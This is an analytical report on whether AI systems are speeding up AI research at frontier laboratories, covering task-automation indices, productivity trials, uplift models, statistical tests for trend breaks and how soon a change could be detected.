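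AI also does jobs that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting it as four years saved would exaggerate its value, because Anthropic would probably never have spent that long on the problem.

### Rating research task by task

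A list of research tasks can show which parts of the job AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed such a list in June 2026, modelled on a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The list divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers operations, such as watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to users.

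Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. It also doesn't know which tasks would have to be automated for progress to take off, and future AI systems might do research in a way that makes a list of human tasks irrelevant.

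Anthropic adopted the scale for an index of its own work. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries, of which 378 are the most specific kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned its level. More than 90 per cent of the work reached at least level 3, and none reached level 5.

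This covers far more of the research process than a line count, but it has its own biases. A Claude model judges how much Claude contributes, so its ratings need to be compared regularly with those of human experts. Anthropic built the list from work done in July, when agents were already common, so it may include many small jobs that exist only because AI made them easy. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much value those tasks contribute.

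The sharp rise from February to August is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because steady improvement can produce a steep rise when many tasks cross the same threshold at about the same time. Suppose the tasks' automation levels form a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a constant speed. If the share of tasks above level 4 went from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, it would reach about 85 per cent in the next six and then flatten out.

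How well a model chooses what to work on is especially hard to rate. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A Claude model that knew how the session ended then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent. The test is therefore stronger evidence that models are improving at catching mistakes than that they choose research directions as well as people do.

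### Controlled trials

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

This result is now outdated as a measure of AI, since the models dated from early 2025 and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. It is still the best reason to distrust surveys, because the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

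METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer models and says the data suggest that AI now speeds developers up materially, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help so much. For example, if AI makes half of a developer's work three times faster and the other half 1.1 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.6. If the developer keeps the first half out of the trial, METR measures only 1.1.

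Developers also began to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises four tasks in parallel might take twice as long on each and still finish twice as many in a day. A trial that times individual tasks would record this as a slowdown.

METR has looked for alternatives, and in one attempt Amy Deng analysed 5,305 records of coding sessions by its technical staff. Such records can at best give an upper limit on the productivity gain from AI, partly because they include tasks that nobody would have done without it. A trial inside a frontier laboratory would be much more informative, but staff there might refuse to give up AI for half of their work.

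### Why a faster step need not make a faster project

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But if this kind of optimisation takes up a tenth of the time on a project, doing it instantly makes the project only 11 per cent faster.

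The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of time that a step used to take and s is the speed-up of that step. If coding takes half the time, making it ten times faster speeds up the project by 1.8, and making it a hundred times faster speeds it up by 1.98. Anthropic has already run into this limit. People can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

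When AI does research, people may still have to choose the problem and write the scoring rules, as they did in one of Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

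Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays fixed. When code takes little effort to write, researchers can use more of it in place of other work. For example, they might try twenty versions of an idea instead of taking a day to decide which is best.

### From eightfold code to a labour uplift above two

Thomas Kwa of METR used this possibility to estimate labour uplift from Anthropic's code output. He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

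research output = code^b × other work^(1−b)

The exponent b is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code they produce rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on b. The factor is 2 if b is one third and 4.3 if b is 0.7.

Kwa's more surprising finding is that the uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. In one version of the model, coding is 23 times faster and takes up only 17 per cent of working time, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a speed-up of about fourfold is enough to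 explain the eightfold output, and the uplift is 3.1.

When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

The main objection is that eight times as many lines may not be equivalent to eight times as much code written without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, finished tasks contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when developers could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. If AI code takes 1.5 times as many lines and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

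Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, though the newer models weren't much wordier. But his reply doesn't rule out a growing amount of useless code. Kwa assumes in his model that researchers divide their time sensibly, and he concedes that researchers may write more code because it has become fun.

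If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that either code can replace some of that other work, and the uplift is probably above two, or researchers are producing a lot of code they don't need. Line counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic could by checking how much of its new code ends up in successful experiments or released models.

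### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

A labour uplift doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. In the growth model, research effort is L^α K^(1−α), where L is labour and K is R&D compute. If labour and compute matter equally (α = 0.5), parallel work carries no penalty, and compute stays on its old path, then a fourfold labour uplift multiplies research effort by 4^0.5 = 2, and laboratories find efficiency gains twice as fast.

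Estimates of the uplift needed for that doubling vary widely. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a higher guess. It also reports the figures implied by a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and a statement from Anthropic.

| Basis | Labour uplift needed to double the pace | Effect of a fourfold uplift |
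|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 2.1× |
| Equal weights for labour and compute | 4 | 2.0× |
| Redwood Research | About 5 | 1.8× |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 | 1.6× |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.3× |

*The last column assumes that the weight of labour stays constant. The estimates do not all define progress in the same way.*

Anthropic's figure would mean that labour has a weight of less than 0.2. Redwood Research is very sceptical of it, and expects that a fortyfold labour uplift would much more than double the pace. The weight could also fall as labour becomes abundant, if AI researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could learn more with little effort by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

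The effect on capability is smaller again, because some of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs. The pace multiplier, the current rate of capability progress divided by the earlier rate, is

pace multiplier = (1 − s) + s × m

where m is the speed-up in finding efficiency gains and s is efficiency's share of growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. In the earlier worked example, efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fourfold, so s is 0.44. Doubling the growth of efficiency then gives a pace multiplier of 1.44. Instead of rising 16 points a year, the ECI rises about 23. With Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 and equal weights, the multiplier is only about 1.26, or 20 points a year. Anthropic could therefore have more than doubled its researchers' effective output while outsiders saw only a modest change in the capability trend.

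This also explains how Kwa's estimate can be compatible with Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview, which put AI's contribution "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. With a labour weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research progress by a factor of about 1.8.

Kwa still finds the situation alarming, since R&D compute is growing too. He calculates that if compute rose eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go five times faster. That figure overstates the change in trend, because compute was already growing fast before AI agents arrived. Much of that growth was needed to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find.

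For the same reason, a constant labour uplift produces only a one-time jump like the one described earlier. Suppose efficiency and research effort each used to grow threefold a year, and labour and compute have equal weight. To keep efficiency growing ninefold a year, which is double its old logarithmic rate, labour uplift would have to multiply by nine every year.

Anthropic's code figures suggest slower growth than that. Output per person rose 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's square-root rule, labour uplift rose about 1.8-fold over those six months, a rate of 3.2-fold a year. If that rate continued, efficiency growth would settle at about 5.4-fold a year instead of threefold, and capability would rise slightly less than 25% faster than before.

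### When the feedback sustains itself

Whether AI's help with research can sustain an acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper METR summarised in July 2026, multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. A unit of efficiency is a 2.72-fold gain. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the return to research, the ECI points added by each unit of efficiency, and the fractional rise in research effort for each ECI point. If the return is one and each unit adds 6.5 ECI points, the threshold is about 15 per cent more research effort for each ECI point, as mentioned earlier.

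Feedback below the threshold can still add a lot. At 9 per cent, the paper's rough estimate for the period since early 2025, one extra ECI point eventually brings another 0.56 points, which bring 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Feedback would therefore more than double the progress from other sources, such as larger training runs, without making it self-sustaining.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. It comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff may overestimate their own speed-up. The gain was also in human productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of research. If labour counts for half, research effort only doubled over those 16 points, a rise of 4.4 per cent per point. One extra ECI point would then eventually grow to only 1.4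 points.

The code figures allow a rough check on whether the latest models add more than this average. If Anthropic's models improved at the frontier's long-run rate of 14 ECI points a year, they gained seven points in the six months when labour uplift rose 1.8-fold. Effective labour then rose by about 9 per cent per point, and research effort by about 4 per cent if labour counts for half. Both figures are well below 15 per cent, but the calculation covers only two quarters and omits any help AI gives with work other than coding.

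The extra research effort per ECI point can also be estimated from spending data. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, it equals the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model improves each unit of their work. Cunningham and colleagues put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. For the feedback to sustain itself, running AI researchers would have to take up half of the R&D budget at the upper value and all of it at the lower value.

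Laboratories haven't published this share. It is probably still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments, but it could be rising quickly, since the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding has grown a hundredfold. The method would underestimate the feedback if laboratories have been too slow to move money towards AI researchers. Quarterly figures for this share would be more useful than another survey because they would show how much laboratories are willing to pay for AI's contribution to research.

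Even self-sustaining progress might be narrow at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the results, but improves much less at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Algorithmic efficiency would accelerate, possibly without faster growth in the wider economy. Progress could also broaden suddenly, for example if a narrow system discovered a method that let models learn new skills from far fewer examples.

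## Testing whether a trend has changed

If AI is speeding up AI research, the capability trend should eventually become steeper. This is hard to check because there are so few data points. Of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that only 17 set a new record on the ECI. One unusually good model or a convenient choice of dates can therefore make a steady trend look like an acceleration.

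### How to compare rival trends

The result can depend on which measure of capability the analyst chooses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's model set what were then records on the full ECI, with 166 points, and on a mathematics-only version, with 170. On the software version, Astra scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, so a chart of software records would leave Astra out.

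The analyst also has to decide which models to count. Most studies keep only models that beat every earlier one, but this gives a period with many small releases more weight than a period with one large release. One remedy is to draw a straight line from each record to the next, so that every day has a value. Another is to use only the main numbered models from the largest laboratories. Including unreleased models can also change the result. According to Globaia, METR's November estimate of Anthropic's recent slope is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes more unreleased models.

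Next, the analyst fits several curves to the scores. Suppose that four record-setting models, released six months apart, score 130, 134, 138 and 145. The best straight line misses these scores by up to 1.2 points. A quadratic, which can bend upwards, comes within half a point of all four. The line predicts 149 for the next model, and the quadratic predicts about 153. The quadratic's closer fit is only weak evidence for it, because it has one more adjustable number than the line and so can never fit the same data worse. If the fifth model scores 149, the apparent bend was probably noise.

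Analysts can run the same test on past data without waiting for a fifth model. In expanding-window cross-validation, they fit each curve to only the earliest scores and measure how far its predictions miss the scores that followed. Then they add the next model to the data and repeat until they run out of models. They choose the curve with the smallest average error. Curves that bend to follow noise tend to have larger errors, because the noise in later scores is different.

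### The acceleration of 2024

The simplest model of a changed trend is two straight lines joined at a hinge. A computer tries many hinge dates, finds the best pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates on the 17 record-setting models and got the best fit with the hinge at 8 April 2024. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

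A hinged line fits better than a straight one even when the trend has not changed, so the comparison needs a penalty for the hinged line's extra adjustable numbers. Statisticians commonly use the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which both measure how badly a line fits and add a penalty for each adjustable number. The penalty is 2 in the AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of data points in the BIC, which is about 2.8 for 17 models. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. The hinged line adds a second slope and the date when the slope changes.

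| Model | Adjustable numbers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinged line | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

*Lower is better.*

The hinged line scores better on both measures, and its lead converts to odds of about 13.5 to 1 in its favour on the AIC and 5.7 to 1 on the BIC. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of its data, and the hinged line scored better in 90 per cent of them on the AIC and about 80 per cent on the BIC.

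The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90 per cent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI warns that ECI scores before 2023 are very uncertain, although leaving them out didn't change its conclusions much.

The odds probably also overstate the evidence, because they treat the break date as one extra number, when searching through 5,000 dates gives the break many chances to fit noise. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at judging research experiments, corrects for such a search. It fits separate lines before and after every possible break date with at least three models on each side, then calculates an F-statistic, which is larger the better two lines fit compared with one. The highest F for one of its measures was 7.2. With eight or more models, that would pass the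 usual 5 per cent test if someone had chosen the date in advance. But the highest of many F values is often large by chance, and after correcting for the search, the probability of one this high without a real break was 12 per cent. *TasteVal* therefore kept a single line for that measure, but reported a break in December 2025 for another.

Other analyses support a change of pace in 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That was just under their twofold threshold for an acceleration, so it would not have counted as one under a strict yes-or-no rule. Epoch AI applied its method to METR's time horizons and found a break in October 2024, with growth 40 per cent faster afterwards.

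### Eight curves and six months of unseen data

The hinge analysis left open whether a smooth upward curve would have done better than a straight or hinged line. Epoch AI tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using eight kinds of curve and four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test.

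| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Hinged line | One slope, or two joined at a break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
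| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

*Here t is time in years, and the fit chooses the other numbers.*

The time-horizon data are logarithms, so the straight line means a constant doubling time. The exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

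Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the first fits used data up to June 2024. The main measure of error, chosen in advance, was how far each curve missed scores in the following six months. The broad conclusions stayed the same when the analysts dropped each data point in turn and when they tried four rules for which models to include.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

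WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the acceleration on other benchmarks is partly a gain in the skills that laboratories chose to train. But WeirdML V2 had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

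### Why the data favour a one-time change of method

If AI systems had caused the acceleration by improving their successors, the slope should have kept rising as those systems got better. Two separate straight lines instead fit a new method that raises the level of capability and brings a faster but constant rate of progress. The nearly straight rise since September 2024 fits this second pattern, and it still held in the data that Epoch AI analysed in September 2026.

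Comparing models released at about the same time provides a further check. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier without reasoning training, scored 135.2. In February 2025, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8, and GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released three days later, scored 137.6. If AI tools had sped up research in general, both kinds of model should have benefited. The gap suggests that the training method made the difference, although the models also differed in size and developer.

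The timing also makes feedback an unlikely cause. Matheus Popst argues in a forum comment that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools noticeably helped researchers. He dates this help to around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but his evidence is anecdotal. Even so, the models of early 2024 were far too weak to have done much research.

The reasoning split also helps to explain why the hinge analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A hinged line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach a group of points that are suddenly higher. On Epoch AI's September figures, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, seven months before any model on the upper line existed. The best date for a hinge may therefore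 be months away from the event that caused the change.

The split has two weaknesses. "Reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. Epoch AI also chose the split after it knew that reasoning models had done well, an advantage the other curves lacked. The study is good evidence about the cause of the 2024 acceleration, but it can't rule out that feedback from AI began to add to the trend in 2026.

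Epoch AI also could not settle on a growth rate. On each individual measure, several accelerating curves also predicted well, because these curves hardly differ over six months. Suppose one forecast rises at a constant 14 points a year, while another starts at 14 points a year and its yearly rate increases by 4 points every year. After six months the second is only half a point higher, which is less than the error in a typical model's score. After two years it is 8 points higher. The test can therefore show that progress has become faster since 2023 but still leave a wide range of forecasts for 2028.

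None of the eight curves levels off, although a hinged line can bend downwards. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's time horizons with a model that does level off, made of two S-shaped curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning. In this fit, growth in base capabilities peaked in November 2024. Growth from reasoning would peak soon after the paper came out in February 2026, and a plateau would follow unless somebody made another breakthrough of similar size.

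The paper judged each curve by how well it matched the same data used to fit it, which is a weak test for an S-curve. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of 100, reaches 7.5 after three years, compared with 8 if there were no ceiling. Errors in time horizons are much larger than that difference, so the early data contain almost no information about the height of the ceiling. The lack of any flattening by November 2026 counts against an early plateau, but not against a later one.

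### How the choice of breakpoint changes the speed-up

In April 2026, Anthropic published a slope test in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company used its own version of the ECI, which combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted a two-part line to the scores of the Anthropic models that had set company records. It did this three times, each time placing the break at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview.

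The same scores gave estimated speed-ups from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the break was placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the result, reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If the new line passes through the last model, then

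new slope = old slope + (points above the old trend) / (years since the break)

Suppose that the old slope was 16 points a year and the last model is 6 points above the old trend.

| Break placed before the last model | New slope | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22 points a year | 1.4× |
| 4.5 months | 32 points a year | 2.0× |
| 2 months | 52 points a year | 3.3× |

*Illustrative numbers. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 two months before.*

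Measurement error also affects the estimated speed-up more when the break is late. With the break two months back, an error of 3 points in the last score would put the speed-up anywhere from 2.1 to 4.4 times. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it.

The last point matters a lot even in a fit without a break. If a model in the middle of a series gets a fluke score, the scores on either side keep the line roughly where it was. The last model has no later neighbours, and its distance from the average date gives it more leverage on the slope. In the earlier example with four scores, replacing the final 145 with 142 lowers the straight line's next prediction by 3 points and the quadratic's by almost 7.

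Anthropic tested how fragile its result was by removing groups of benchmarks and models and measuring the slopes again. It also recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This helps guard against false alarms, because a test that signals a break at every release can't identify a real one. The size of the bend varied a lot across these checks, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that outside analysts believed Mythos Preview was on trend on the public ECI.

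A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but said it couldn't publish the details.

### What an unusually large training run would do

A model trained with far more compute than its predecessors can score above the trend without any change in the pace of research. By the ECI conversion given earlier, a model 6 points above trend needs about 2.5 times the effective compute expected for its date. Since training compute grows about fivefold a year, a laboratory could reach that level by doing its next big training run seven months early. If its training compute then returned to the usual path, the extra points would gradually disappear.

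Such a jump can easily look like an acceleration in a slope test. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its size and cites the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, as evidence. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days later, and it landed almost exactly on the old trend line. This supports the view that Mythos Preview was an exception and that the old trend still holds, at least for models of the usual size. It shows little about feedback, because Mythos Preview could not have helped much with its successor in nine days.

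Opus 4.7 also shows a weakness in counting only record-setting models. Mythos Preview had already scored higher, so Anthropic's rule excluded Opus 4.7, a more ordinary model that would have lowered the slope. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar size, or by plotting capability against training compute where estimates exist. More releases at the larger size would help most, because they would show whether the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

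Claude Fable 5.2 set the newest record on the public index with a score of 174, about 6 points above the reasoning trend. Epoch AI had calculated from its September data that the next record-setting model, if released in the second week of November, had a 90 per cent probability of scoring between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, and about one such model in twenty would score that high or higher even if the trend had not changed.

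Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 earlier records raises the slope of a single fitted line from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. Starting a new line at Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in June, gives about 27 points a year. Epoch AI calls Fable 5.2's result "just one data point". Recent scores also tend to change. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 to 169 within months, and a new scoring method shifted the scores of strong models by about a point on average.

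### Choices to fix before looking at the data

Most of these problems arise when analysts make choices after seeing which ones produce an interesting result. Analysts should write down the following before new scores arrive:

1. **The measure.** Name the index and the benchmarks in it, and recalculate old and new scores together. If there are separate indexes for mathematics and software, commit to reporting both.
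2. **The models.** Decide whether to include unreleased models, small variants and models that don't set records. Use one kind of date throughout, either the release or the end of training.
3. **The rival curves.** Include a straight line, a one-time jump, a lasting change of slope, a smooth acceleration and an S-curve, so that the test can find any of the regimes.
4. **The break date.** Take it from a known event, such as the first use of a new training method. Otherwise search every date and correct for the search, as *TasteVal* did.
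5. **The error to minimise.** Choose how far ahead the curves must predict. Six months gives more tests, but twelve months separates the curves better.
6. **The last point.** Require at least three models after the break, and report the result with and without the newest one.
7. **Unusual training runs.** Set in advance how far a model's training compute can depart from the trend before the analysis treats it separately.
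8. **The alarm.** State how large a speed-up or slowdown counts as a change, and how often a steady trend may trigger the alarm by chance. With a threshold of 1.9 instead of 2, Ho and colleagues would have declared an acceleration in 2024.

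## How soon a change could be detected

Even a test with every choice fixed in advance detects a change only after a delay. Part of the delay is indicator lag, the time before the change affects a given figure, such as chip sales or a benchmark score. The rest is statistical delay, the time an analyst then needs to collect enough figures to rule out chance. More data or a better test can shorten the statistical delay, but shortening the lag requires an indicator closer to the research itself, and most of those are private.

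### From chip orders to productivity figures

The slowest steps are physical. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that a company waits about half a year for tens of thousands of chips and one to two years for a new data centre. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and a new factory takes four to five. Every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Some projects are faster, such as the first phase of xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days.

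Forethought puts the time to train a new model at about three months, but Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs also increase the lag before a change can be detected, because developers may be unable to use a method discovered during one run until the next.

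Laboratory staff can use a finished model before customers do, but laboratories rarely disclose how long before. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed its researchers about working with Claude Mythos Preview. It released the model in April, so the researchers had it for at least a week before release and probably longer. The estimates below assume one to three months, which is a guess.

Benchmark results appear soon after a model's release. The index that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 already had scores for two models released on 13 August. Investigations inside a laboratory take longer. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November.

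Spending figures are about two months old when they appear. Epoch AI published an estimate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 seven weeks after the quarter ended, on 18 November. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its studies, included Broadcom's chip shipments for the same quarter within ten weeks of its end.

Revenue has a further lag, because customers first have to adopt a new model. Growth in the industry's total revenue can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company starts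 with 90 per cent of revenue and keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 per cent and keeps growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Productivity statistics are the last to reflect a change, far too late for judging which regime holds. Governments publish them within a few months of the end of a quarter, but businesses may need years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

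| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Delivery of a large chip order | About 6 months |
| Construction of a data centre | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for the largest |
| Training | 3–9 months |
| Internal use before release | Weeks to months, rarely disclosed |
| Outside benchmark tests | 1–3 weeks |
| Outside investigation of a laboratory | About 3 months |
| Spending and revenue figures | About 2 months after the quarter ends |
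| Productivity statistics | A few months after the quarter ends, following years of adoption |

A change in the pace of research can skip some steps. If AI agents double the rate at which a laboratory finds better methods, the change reaches public benchmark scores after training, internal use and testing. This takes about four to seven months if the training run lasts three months, and can take a year if it lasts nine.

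### Which indicator moves first

In a software-driven takeoff, labour uplift should rise first, followed by algorithmic efficiency, but data on both are mostly private. Capability would rise after the next training run, and revenue after that. Chip sales might not change early on, because the scenario Forethought analyses needs no additional hardware.

A plateau would also appear first inside a laboratory. New methods would stop helping in small experiments, or a model from a large training run would score lower than researchers had predicted from smaller runs. Outsiders would notice smaller gains in the next few releases. Data centre construction would slow last, because companies commit to it years before the sites open. Continued construction in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against a plateau that began in 2026.

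A compute bottleneck reverses this order, because chip rents and delivery times rise while laboratories are still releasing models trained before the shortage. Construction gives even earlier warning, since a large data centre not started by the end of 2026 will probably add no compute before 2028. A shortage of training data or human judgement would be much harder to see from outside, because neither has a public price like the hourly rent of a chip.

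Outsiders are therefore likely to see a compute bottleneck early and a software-driven takeoff late, although the takeoff would leave them less time to respond.

### What the gap between internal and public models hides

If a laboratory always releases its models three months after staff begin to use them, the public trend is three months behind the internal one. The two trends have the same slope, and a change in slope appears publicly three months late. If the delay changes, the public slope can differ from the internal one.

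Changes in release delay can make a laboratory that has doubled its pace look the same, in public scores, as one whose pace hasn't changed. Suppose capability inside one laboratory used to rise by 14 ECI points a year and now rises by 28. Over the next year, the laboratory also becomes more cautious, and the gap between internal use and release grows from three months to six. Its public models improve by only 17.5 points that year. If another laboratory stays at 14 points a year but rushes its releases, cutting the gap from six months to three, its public models also improve by 17.5 points.

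Anthropic's data suggest that including internal models makes a change in the rate of progress easier to detect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), Mowshowitz argued that someone who looked only at the company's public models could explain their scores by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Scores for internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Adding them raises the estimated speed-up only slightly, from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, but analysts need the extra points after the jump to tell a jump from a steeper slope. Outside evaluators usually lack these data. METR's capability update that month, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered only public models.

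Outsiders also lack access to much of the laboratories' own analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said AI was accelerating the company's research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

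Even an evaluator with access may not be able to share what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

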